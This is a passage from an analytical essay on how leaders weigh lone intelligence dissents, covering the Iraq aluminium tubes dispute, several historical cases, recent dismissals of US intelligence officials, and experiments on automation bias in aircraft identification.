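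She would not have seen the dissenters' best evidence, that the tubes had exactly the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets, because neither passage in the key judgments mentions it. According to Barstow and colleagues, the Senate committee found that a chart in the body of the estimate compared the tubes with Zippe's centrifuge but left out the Iraqi rocket. INR also conceded that Iraq might be running a full weapons programme, although the evidence did not show it. A hurried reader could take that as a milder version of the majority view.

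### From the estimate to the Security Council

Between April 2001 and September 2002 the CIA wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes, many of them only for senior policymakers. Two of the reports went to Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials in March 2002. Several congressional and intelligence officials with access to the reports told Barstow and colleagues that none of them informed readers of the Energy Department's dissent. CIA officials said that the reports described the debate in general terms and that analysts had explained it repeatedly in briefings. A senior administration official recalled at least six such briefings. The WMD Commission, which could read the documents, also writes that the CIA noted the disagreement but stressed that everyone agreed the tubes could work in centrifuges. The reports were still secret when the reporters wrote, so the public could not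 check who was right.

CIA director George Tenet, who saw President Bush six mornings a week, told the Senate committee that he was unaware of the dispute until September 2002. He explained that he did not expect to hear of dissents "until the issue gets joined" at the highest levels. If his account is accurate, he could not have told the president about the dissent during its first 16 months.

By the time he did, senior officials had made public claims about the tubes. On 8 September Cheney said he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to build a nuclear weapon. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the same day that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Two administration officials told Barstow and colleagues that Rice knew of a debate at the time but learned of the rocket theory only soon afterwards. The CIA first acknowledged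 the dissent in writing in a paper later that month. The paper, as quoted by the commission, said that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, but that the Army's experts had found this highly unlikely. Readers could not tell from this that the "some" included the people who built America's centrifuges.

In early October the president reportedly received the dissent in the President's Summary, a one-page digest of the estimate written for him. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) quotes a sentence from it in which most agencies linked the tubes to enrichment, while INR and Energy thought conventional weapons more likely. Senior officials told Waas that Tenet handed Bush the page and that Bush read it in Tenet's presence. The White House refused to release the page, even to Congress's intelligence committees, so the sentence on the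 tubes rests on Waas's sources. The WMD Commission quotes a different line from the page, INR's judgment that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort", so the page did include INR's dissent on the larger question of reconstitution. In July 2003 Rice told reporters that if there were doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate, nobody had communicated them to the president, the vice president or her. Either line is difficult to reconcile with that statement.

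It is unclear what Bush made of the page. Less than a week after he received it, he told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq had tried to buy tubes for gas centrifuges, and he did not mention the disagreement. Tenet later said he had made clear to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one, and an administration official told Barstow and colleagues that people there understood this all along. In January 2003, White House officials helping to draft a speech for Secretary of State Colin Powell told the intelligence agencies that the nuclear case was weak. If these accounts are right, officials had privately discounted the tubes to some degree but kept using them in public, and the dissent failed more because officials did not act on it than because they did not weigh it. In an address that month, Bush described the tubes as "suitable for nuclear weapons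 production". Few listeners could have noticed any doubt in this phrase, but an official who vetted the address said they had chosen it carefully to allow for Energy's doubts, because it did not assert that the tubes were actually in centrifuges.

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but most people saw a public white paper that the CIA released a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two line by line. The white paper had no reference to the dissents of Energy, INR or the Air Force, only phrases such as "most analysts assess", and it omitted the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. Senator John Kerry, who voted for the war resolution, had not read the estimate and relied on a briefing from Tenet, his spokeswoman told the Times. At the time of the vote, Kerry said that according to the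 CIA's report, all US intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, voted against the resolution, partly because of his doubts about the tubes.

The dissent was then missing from some later documents. When Iraq gave the UN a declaration of its weapons in December 2002, CIA analysts assessed it for the president and criticised Iraq for not explaining the tubes. Experts at Energy and INR had no chance to review the assessment, and an Energy official complained by email that the CIA's weapons analysts were "essentially directing foreign policy in this matter". *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee also found INR's dissent on African uranium missing from that assessment. However, Waas reports that a memorandum on the tubes, circulated to Rice, Cheney and dozens of other officials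 on 10 January 2003, set out the views of INR, Energy and the IAEA.

Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 shows most clearly how a leader handled the dissent, because INR was his own intelligence office. A year earlier, it had sent him a report on why the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. In detailed memos in the days before the speech, it called some of the draft's language on the tubes "egregious errors". Kerr reports that the drafters removed most of the material INR objected to, but not all of it. They cut a claim that the pressure of Powell's hand would deform a tube enough for Iraq to reject it. Powell also told the council that experts disagreed about the tubes, which other officials had seldom done in public. But he attributed the rocket theory to "other experts and the Iraqis themselves", and he said that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded those of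 comparable American rockets. Two days before the speech, INR had warned him against that claim and named an American rocket with the same alloy and similar tolerances.

Powell's spokesman said that Powell had listened to the various views and, because he was speaking for the United States, went with the intelligence agencies' overall judgment as Tenet conveyed it. That is a defensible reason for presenting the majority view, but it does not explain why he repeated a specific claim that his own experts had told him was wrong.

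Even a leader who fully heeded INR might have gone to war. INR's dissent in the key judgments concerned only the nuclear programme, and the majority also held that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. INR itself believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear arms. The worked example used a threshold of 75 percent, but the record does not show what Bush's threshold was.

### Why the majority prevailed

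Senior officials had committed themselves before the estimate existed. Cheney said on 26 August 2002 that Iraq had resumed its efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and Kerr notes that Congress, not the administration, requested the estimate. Their commitment explains much about how they used the tubes as evidence, but it cannot explain why most agencies believed the centrifuge theory. The CIA adopted the theory in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and long before the campaign for war.

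Neither the Senate committee nor the WMD Commission found that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Three Democratic senators disagreed, writing that officials' public statements and repeated requests for revisions amounted to pressure. An expected war can also influence analysts without anyone pressing them. An Energy Department analyst at the coordination meetings said there had been no pressure, but conceded to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

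The CIA's control over what leaders read explains more of the record. Its analysts wrote and presented the president's daily briefing, and its director was his chief intelligence adviser. The Senate committee concluded that this let the agency present its analysis without explaining dissenting views. The same advantage helps explain the 15 reports and the December assessment. It also affected the testing. Joe told the committee that he had not asked Energy to help test the tubes because "we funded it", though his superiors defended his work and said his words were out of context. A committee of experts from across the government existed to settle nuclear disputes of this kind, but it met only once on the tubes, in early August 2002. The organisers postponed a second meeting, and a third never took place.

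Administration officials told the Times reporters that they had relied on Tenet's repeated assurances. Beck (2005), in *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics*, puts INR's staff at no more than about 350 people and describes its reports as among the most highly regarded in government. She attributes its failure to persuade to rivalry among agencies. Whatever the exact cause, INR lacked the CIA's access to the president, and its good reputation did not make up for that.

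The number of agencies also mattered, mostly because officials could cite it. Powell spoke of "most U.S. experts", and White House officials pointed out in 2004 that the agencies, including Energy, had largely agreed that Iraq had revived its programme. Energy had the strongest objection to the main evidence but endorsed the conclusion, which hurt INR's case because anyone could answer the objection by pointing to the endorsement. The agreement on the other side was also weaker than it looked, because the CIA drew confidence from the Army center, whose analysts did not know the size of the Iraqi rocket. Counting both as separate opinions on the rockets would be correlation neglect.

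Haste is a weaker explanation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its 2004 report, quotes the official in charge as saying that the work took three weeks. One Energy analyst complained that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". Another thought the result fair, because the department had got its position on the tubes into the text. The committee concluded that more time might have fixed minor inaccuracies but not the fundamental flaws. The history of the tubes supports that conclusion, since the agencies had already argued about them for 17 months without settling anything. But haste kept at least one dissent out of the estimate. An INR analyst who disagreed with the majority about Iraq's drones told the committee that he had not joined the Air Force's objection because of the speed of the process.

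The dissent's placement probably mattered more to Congress than to the president. An INR analyst told the committee that many readers never get past the key judgments. John McLaughlin, the acting CIA director in 2004, conceded that these were not adequately qualified, but argued that anyone who read the estimate "from cover to cover" would find plenty to debate. That was little help to a senator reading the white paper. The president had a single page that included INR's view. If Waas's account is right, that page also included the dissent on the tubes, so the dissent's position in the longer document can't explain what he did with it.

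### A failure that needed no machine

Humans wrote everything in this dispute, and the majority's text was not especially polished. One CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the estimate "didn't flow very well" because it was assembled from earlier papers. A leader could pass over the dissent without trusting a machine too much or mistaking smooth writing for accuracy. The case therefore supports the premise that leaders can underweight a sound dissent when humans wrote everything, but it doesn't support the other two premises. People remember the tubes partly because the dissenters turned out to be right, so the case can't show how often this happens. Estimating that would require examining other disputes, including ones in which the lone dissenter was wrong.

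The comparison is still discouraging for an unaided cell. The Department of Energy had laboratories and people who had spent decades on centrifuges, and it could examine the tubes themselves. It objected within a day and repeated the objection for almost two years. The six analysts in the invented crisis have three hours, no special expertise and probably a less accurate estimate. If leaders could pass over Energy's dissent, such a cell would have little reason to expect its evidence alone to get a better hearing. It would need a way to reach the leader without going through the analysts who wrote the majority view.

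Language models might have made some parts of this episode worse. The wrong wall thickness took 14 months to get from a DIA paper into the NIE, so Energy's specialists had time to correct it, and did. If several agencies had drafted from the same model, the same mistake could have appeared in all their papers within an hour.

But a model might well have found the decisive fact too. The dimensions of Iraq's rocket were in inspectors' records and in a secret newsletter that the Energy Department published on the intelligence agencies' shared network in May 2001. The Army's rocket analysts said they had not seen either. Software is good at matching measurements across thousands of documents, and an analyst with such a tool could have had the answer in minutes. A cell that refuses the tool gives up this help, and on the tubes it would have needed somebody who happened to remember the 1996 inspection.

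## Other dissents, heeded and ignored

Famous cases such as the tubes are a poor guide to how often leaders ignore sound dissent. Few people study a mistaken dissent that a president sensibly ignored. A dissent that worked can be just as obscure, because if a warning leads a government to prevent an attack, there is no attack to investigate, and the warning may even look like a false alarm.

Suppose that over some decades agencies record 100 lone dissents, that 20 of them are right, and that leaders follow 14 of those 20. The other six cases end badly and become the subject of inquiries and books. Leaders in this example ignore 30 percent of the sound dissents, but someone who knows only the books would conclude that they ignore all of them. She would also know nothing about the 80 wrong dissents, most of which the leaders may have been right to reject. Replacing these invented numbers with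 real ones would require a record of every dissent, whether it was right, and what the leader did with it.

### The missing tally

Nobody appears to have kept such a record. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of US estimates between 1950 and 1973 at 1,500, but most of the recent ones are still classified.

*How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes how the agencies reviewed more than 200 of their estimates between 1955 and 1962, in what they called validity studies. Most of the studies found that the main conclusions had held up. Some found serious mistakes, such as a 1956 estimate that gave a settlement in Algeria a somewhat better than even chance within a year. The studies gave no percentages, and Marchio could find no standard method behind their judgments. He gives no count of how the dissents fared.

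Abbot Smith, the deputy head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates (the forerunner of the NIC), wrote the longest of these studies, on the Soviet Union. He thought the worst errors came from "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur" in the Soviet bloc. A dissenter who expected more change than the majority could have helped counter that resistance, but the study leaves open whether there was one.

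In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Smith explained why he had given up on scoring the estimates in full. A reviewer would have to check at least 25,000 judgments, many of them in papers that also carried dissenting footnotes. Most of the judgments were too easy to deserve credit, and many others forecast the results of steps the United States never took. Sometimes American policy changed the outcome. Marchio cites a 1955 estimate that expected Brazil to move left. It did not, partly because Washington then gave it substantial aid. Later in the 1970s, someone scored political forecasts for a year, and half the events never resolved either way.

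The situation has improved only a little. In *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the agencies have never systematically evaluated the accuracy of their estimates, and that it is unfair to judge them on a handful of perceived failures. By 2016, according to Marchio, the ODNI had begun to score the key judgments in the reports it reviews each year, but those scores measure the accuracy of the majority view. Friedman (2025) adds in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that in national security it is often impossible to say whether an assessment of uncertainty was right or wrong.

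Written dissents are also an unrepresentative sample of disagreement. Robert Carlin, who ran INR's Northeast Asia division, writes in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005) that managers lose their nerve when faced with a footnote, so some agencies stay silent and hope INR will object for them. The majority sometimes rewrites its text late in the process so that a footnote seems pointless. Because space is short, many footnotes contain little more than "No, not X". Carlin writes that no one expects them to change anyone's mind and that analysts write them largely for the record. If he is right, many dissents fail at the weighing stage partly because they contain so little reasoning.

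### Five disputes

Without a tally, individual cases can at least show how dissents fail or succeed. The five below differ in how far the dissent got.

In the first days of October 1973, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that a large Egyptian exercise beside the Suez Canal was cover for a real crossing. His superior did not pass them on, so Israel's leaders never had the chance to weigh them. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The senior intelligence officers who dismissed similar signs believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons. People often credit INR with foreseeing the war. It had warned in May that fighting by autumn could become more likely than not, but by autumn its analysts had lost that sense of urgency and the bureau was no longer dissenting.

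Cuba in 1962 is the best example of a dissent that changed a decision. An estimate of 19 September discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles on the island. According to Smith, it never called this improbable outright but left readers in no doubt that the estimators thought so. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles already arriving in Cuba made most sense as protection for something more valuable. He was on his honeymoon in France when the estimate was approved and argued by cable with his deputy, but the estimators did not change their text.

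After McCone came back, he pressed for spy planes to fly over western Cuba again. Reports from agents on the island also pointed to that area. President Kennedy approved a flight, and on 14 October it photographed the missiles. McCone had failed to persuade his own analysts, but he did not need to, because he could argue for a simple way to find out. The head of the CIA also has a much better chance of getting a flight than six analysts do. Robert Kennedy later wrote, in a passage Smith quotes, that no official had suggested to the president that the build-up would include strategic missiles, but McCone had raised the possibility with the president in August. If someone that close to the events could forget the dissent, other dissents that leaders heeded have probably disappeared from the record too.

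Kent (1994), in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of essays by Smith's superior, defends the Cuba estimate as a reasonable reading of the evidence. In his view, the analysts missed the missiles because they could not believe the Soviet leader would make such a mistake. By that standard, the majority's estimate could deserve more weight than McCone's hunch even though it turned out to be wrong. But the drawbacks of a flight were minor compared with the danger, so even a small chance that McCone was right justified one.

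A lone dissent from the estimates of Soviet missiles a year earlier was wrong. US agencies had greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by about 1961. Smith explains that they had almost no hard information beyond one successful test programme, and relied on American experts' opinion of how many missiles a country could build. In September 1961, with new satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. The Soviet Union had only a handful. The Kennedy administration rightly gave the dissent little weight and sided with the majority, and in October a senior defence official told the public that the United States was well ahead. Like the Department of Energy on the tubes, the Air Force had expertise and took part in the estimate. It also stood to gain from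 a large Soviet force, which would help justify more American missiles.

### The bin Laden estimates and Ukraine

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send troops into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the lead CIA analyst put the chance that he was there at 90 or 95 percent, the agency's deputy director at 60, and some other analysts at 40. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* gives a range that starts at 30 or 40 percent. Obama launched the raid, and bin Laden was there.

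The lower estimates clearly reached President Obama, who talked about them afterwards. He found the discussion confusing and said it produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have avoided the confusion, because a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into one number. An equal-weight average of 95, 60 and 40, for example, is 65 percent. They think Obama settled on about 50 percent. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks this misreads him and that he was rejecting the numbers as a guide to the decision.

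Either way, the doubters may not have been arguing against the raid. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center and had ordered a fresh review, reportedly told Obama that even 40 percent was far better than anything they had had in ten years. A president willing to act on a 40 percent chance could accept the lowest estimate and still send the troops. The doubts may also have influenced the choice of a raid over an air strike, since soldiers on the ground could establish who lived there. The leader weighed the minority view more clearly here than in the other disputes, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether dissent had an effect when it does not lower the odds below the level at which the leader would act.

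The raid's success cannot show that the 40 percent estimate was a mistake, because things with a 40 percent chance happen often. Pillar (2015), in *Presidential Judgment and Unpredictable Outcomes*, similarly complains that journalists for years treated Joe Biden's and Hillary Clinton's advice on the raid as a test of their judgment, and that Clinton gained because she had favoured an operation that happened to succeed.

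Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes how the CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly. INR reportedly expected much stronger Ukrainian resistance than other agencies did, partly because it had commissioned opinion polls in Ukraine. How badly the agencies as a whole misjudged this is disputed. According to *Why the U.S. Was Wrong About Ukraine and the Afghan War* (2022), experts on Ukraine had "clearly and repeatedly" warned the White House and Congress before the invasion.

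This dissent was delivered in some form, but the public record does not show whether the president read INR's version or how much it influenced him. Senator Angus King, a member of the intelligence committee, said that with a better forecast the United States might have positioned equipment earlier and sent aid faster. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a decision nobody faced. The United States was sending Ukraine weapons anyway, and officials could have held back for other reasons, such as fear of provoking Russia.

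The five cases do not show how often leaders heed dissent. Of the sound dissents, one never left a lower headquarters, McCone's led to a decision, and the fate of INR's is unknown. The Air Force's dissent was wrong, and leaders passed over it. The low estimates on bin Laden got a proper hearing but probably changed little.

### When leaders listen

Political scientists have tried to explain why leaders heed some assessments and not others. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Agencies mostly counted weapons and looked for changes in military forces. Leaders gave more weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after talking to him. On this account, a leader who has just spoken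 to the neighbouring president will trust her impression of him over a note about missing vehicles, whoever wrote it.

But a leader's impression can be good evidence. Reagan had information about Gorbachev that satellites could not supply, and he judged him better than many of his advisers did. A leader who overrides the agencies on such grounds may be giving them about the right weight. The theory also concerns intentions, so it explains little about technical questions such as the wall thickness of the tubes, of which no leader had a personal impression. And it predicts that a leader will sometimes welcome a dissent, when the dissent agrees with her impression and the majority does not.

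Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders press intelligence agencies hardest when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and need the support of opponents at home, because an agency's endorsement helps them sell the policy. Vietnam is one of his main cases. In 1967 CIA analysts thought the communist forces in the South numbered around half a million. The US military command in Saigon kept its figure near 300,000, partly by leaving out part-time militia. President Johnson's government was telling a doubtful public that the war was going well, and a much higher total would have embarrassed it. That November the CIA's director, Richard Helms, signed an estimate that left the militia out of the total. The agency had dropped its dissent, so it did not appear in the estimate that leaders received. The communists launched the Tet offensive less than three months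 later.

The military also had a case, because many of the militia were poorly armed villagers and counting them as soldiers could overstate the enemy's strength. The offensive was a shock mainly because of its scale and timing, which a larger total alone would not have predicted. It is also hard to distinguish pressure from an honest wish for a usable number. *Breaking the ONE* (2022), a study of the end of the Office of National Estimates, finds that many policymakers wanted estimates closer to their policy needs, which is consistent with either.

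Rovner's theory is also better at explaining why leaders bend what agencies say in public than what leaders privately believe. It fits the campaign for war in Iraq well, but CIA analysts had settled on the centrifuge theory before that campaign began. A crisis lasting hours may involve no public campaign, though a leader can still commit herself quickly by reassuring an ally or sending an order.

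Jervis emphasizes the beliefs people hold before any policy is at stake. *Why Intelligence Fails*, his study of the Iranian revolution of 1979 and of Iraq, shows how a reasonable belief can become insulated from evidence. American analysts thought the Shah would use force if his position became dangerous, so they took his restraint as a sign that he was safe. Only his fall could have proved them wrong. Leaders also insulate their beliefs from evidence. Asia Times' *Intelligence the god that failed* (2024), an opinion essay, gives Stalin as an extreme case. He was sure that Hitler would not attack in 1941, and officials who brought contrary evidence risked their lives, so they soon stopped.

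Prior beliefs can also come from an earlier failure. According to the Taipei Times, the European intelligence services that refused to believe Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine remembered the American case against Iraq and were wary of trusting Washington again.

The main objection to this explanation is that a strong belief should resist weak evidence. Suppose a dissent brings evidence that is three times as likely if no attack is coming as if one is. A leader who is 90 percent sure of an attack has odds of 9 to 1, which the evidence should reduce to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A leader who is 99 percent sure has odds of 99 to 1, which should fall to 33 to 1, or about 97 percent. If both adjust this way, both have given the dissent the weight it deserves, though an observer would say that the second had ignored it. Whether she was at fault depends on whether she had good reason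 to be 99 percent sure, which the theory does not cover. The theory can also explain almost any failure afterwards, because somebody always held a belief that turned out to be wrong.

These explanations overlap, and none involves how an assessment was written. A leader who has met the adversary, made a promise to an ally or made up her mind is hard to persuade with a dissent, whether or not a model drafted the majority view. The tool could still matter because a leader who gets a model-assisted estimate in the first hour can commit herself before the cell's note arrives.

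### The removals of 2025

A leader's response to one unwelcome assessment also affects whether analysts write the next one. On 13 May 2025 Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, fired the NIC's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. About a week earlier, after an open records request, her office had released a memo in which the council found that Venezuela's government was not coordinating with the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration had used the supposed link to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law.

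Gabbard's office said that the two opposed President Trump but gave no examples, according to ABC News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. It also said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* cites a Fox News report that tied Collins to Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director who had signed a public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. It was unclear whether the firings and the memo were linked, according to Lillis (2025) in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*. When asked about the memo, Gabbard had accused the media of twisting intelligence to undermine the president.

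In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as director of the DIA. Telegraf.news' *Главу военной разведки США уволили после доклада по Ирану* (2025), a Russian-language summary of a Reuters story, says the government gave no official reason. Its unnamed sources pointed to a preliminary DIA assessment, leaked to reporters, that the American strikes of June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes destroyed their targets, and the White House called the assessment completely wrong. Hegseth also dismissed two other senior officers, but the summary does not connect them with the assessment. The assessment could have been mistaken, but that would be a reason to revise it rather than to remove Kruse.

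The pattern since then is mixed. In April 2026 Hegseth fired General Randy George, the Army's head, again without giving a reason. Two weeks into the war with Iran, George had warned that it was using up munitions faster than industry could replace them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the Pentagon, fears of a disrupted war effort* (2026). The article also reports that Hegseth had removed five members of the joint chiefs in a year, so the warning may not be why he fired George.

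The council itself shrank. Gabbard left in June 2026, and her acting successor, Bill Pulte, sent dozens of staff back to their home agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that about 20 people had left the council or lost their places there, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the intelligence committee, welcomed the cuts to an office he considers too large, and CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) quotes a source who called them methodical. The cuts leave fewer council staff to coordinate a joint assessment in which a dissent could appear, though shrinking an office is not the same as punishing its staff for a judgment.

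Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed in July, has since moved the other way in some respects. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, citing the New York Times, says he wants to restore the office's traditional functions. A US official told Reuters that Clayton recognises the council's value (*Little lily pads*, The Straits Times, 2026). He may have limited power to protect it, because CIA director Ratcliffe already acts as the president's main intelligence adviser, according to *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026).

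Nobody has measured how the removals affected dissent. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence to justify the May firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Himes is a political opponent of the president, but his inference has support from the three officials who told Reuters that some analysts now avoid such assessments. The officials did not name the topics, and three accounts cannot show how common this is.

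The removed officials had overseen institutional assessments, some of them joint. If agreement among agencies did not protect Collins, a cell of six named people would be even more exposed. *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* recounts how critics attacked individuals in order to discredit that estimate, and six named dissenters would be easy to attack in the same way. A leader who sees no dissent might also assume that the analysts agree, when some of them had stayed silent out of fear.

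### How strong the first premise is

The cases show that a sound dissent can be stopped before it reaches a leader, as in Israel in 1973, or get too little weight after it does, as with the tubes. They don't show that leaders often ignore lone dissents when humans wrote all the assessments, which was the premise. Leaders can also be right to ignore a lone dissent, as with the Air Force's missile count. A safer claim is that leaders tend to give too little weight to dissent that threatens a commitment they have already made, and that subordinates learn from this what not to write.

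This version supports the larger argument only in part. It gives a reason to doubt that a committed leader would heed an unaided cell, but she would probably treat a dissent written with a model the same way. Showing that the cell faces an extra handicap would require evidence that readers trust machine-made advice more than it deserves, or that they mistake better prose for better judgment.

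## Whether advice gains weight by coming from a machine

If readers trust an assessment more because a machine helped write it, an unaided cell has a handicap that the dissenters of 2002 never faced. Experiments show that people sometimes trust advice more because it comes from a machine and sometimes trust it less. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use automated cockpit systems and found that crews often let a system's output replace their own checks. They called this automation bias. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake tend to abandon it for a human, even when the algorithm is still more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion.

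Relying too much on a machine and wrongly rejecting its output have both led to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries killed three airmen from their own side in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to a fault in the automated identification system and partly to a practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

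Automation bias can lead people to make an *error of commission*, where they act on a wrong output, or an *error of omission*, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The leader in the invented crisis would make an error of commission if she accepted a wrong estimate of 80 percent, and an error of omission if the model's summary left out the missing support vehicles and she assumed there was nothing else to know. An unaided cell is probably most useful against errors of omission, because its members read the reports themselves. The aircraft experiments described next could measure only errors of commission.

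### Friendly or enemy

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, a supposed teammate usually recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer.

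The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was called an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether it had gone through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. The wording was otherwise the same, so any difference in how people treated the two advisers came from the label. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of whether advice gains weight by coming from a machine.

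People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice, and labeling the adviser as human or AI had no consistent effect. They switched more often for the human when the adviser was well tested, and more often for the AI when it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning, because they expect the analyst to make mistakes. On this evidence, an experienced cell would have a slight advantage over a machine, but a cell that looked improvised would not.

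People who had done well in practice were generally harder to sway. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The exception was advice from the well-tested human analyst, after which people switched about 24 percent of the time regardless of their practice results. If leaders behave the same way, one who is confident in her own reading might still listen to a respected human expert after she has stopped listening to a machine.

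The study's main finding is that how often people switch after AI advice varies with their *AI background*, a score that combines knowledge of AI, exposure to the subject and experience of using it. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. They attribute the rise to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little expect too much of it, and those who know a lot have learned when to check.

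A head of government who has sat through some briefings and used a chatbot may well fall in the middle of that range, where reliance is highest. But the curve is weak evidence that she would trust a machine more than a person. Horowitz and Kahn fitted it only to rounds with AI advice, so people in the middle may be more open to advice from anyone. The data are also thin at the upper end, where only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents got full marks on the knowledge questions, so the model's prediction for the most knowledgeable people depends heavily on the type of curve fitted.

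Switching is also not always a mistake, since someone who has misidentified an aircraft should change her answer when she gets correct advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, a background in AI seems to have helped them switch to the right answer. About half of the switches by the least knowledgeable of this group were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 percent for the most knowledgeable. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, the most knowledgeable must have been using the picture to decide when to follow it.

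### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They thought cadets might rely on AI too much, because officers expect to work fast and may not know a system's limits. But cadets take courses on working with AI, which could make them more careful.

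The cadets switched about as often after advice from an AI (6.5%) as after advice from a human (6.1%), and the difference could be chance. The adviser's stated testing mattered much more, with cadets switching 8.5% of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6% for those still in testing. The public's switching rate varied more with the type of adviser (12.1% for AI and 11.1% for humans) than with the level of testing (11.7% and 11.4%), but the difference between AI and human advice was still only one percentage point.

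These rates don't match the paper's tables, which put the overall switching rate about twice as high, at 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public. The paper does not explain the difference. Each rate in the text may be a share of all rounds with advice, instead of a share of the rounds with that type of adviser. The public's rates would then add up to the table's figure, and they do (0.121 + 0.111 = 0.232 and 0.117 + 0.114 = 0.231). The cadets' rates add up to 0.126 and 0.131, a little short of 0.14, so the explanation may be incomplete. If it is roughly right, the cadets switched in about 13 percent of rounds with AI advice and 12 percent of rounds with human advice. The comparison between the two advisers is the same either way.

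A similar problem affects the paper's headline result, that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture, and write that they kept only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Their table has 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets. But 702 members of the public with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 percent of them, would have about 1,580 rounds with AI advice. The same calculation for the cadets, with 44 percent, gives about 519. The table therefore seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right or the person already agreed with it.

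The AI was wrong in about half of those rounds, which would be 796 for the public and 258 for the cadets. The public followed wrong advice 143 times and the cadets 20 times, so the rates when the advice was wrong would be

143 ÷ 796 = 18 percent for the public

20 ÷ 258 = 8 percent for the cadets

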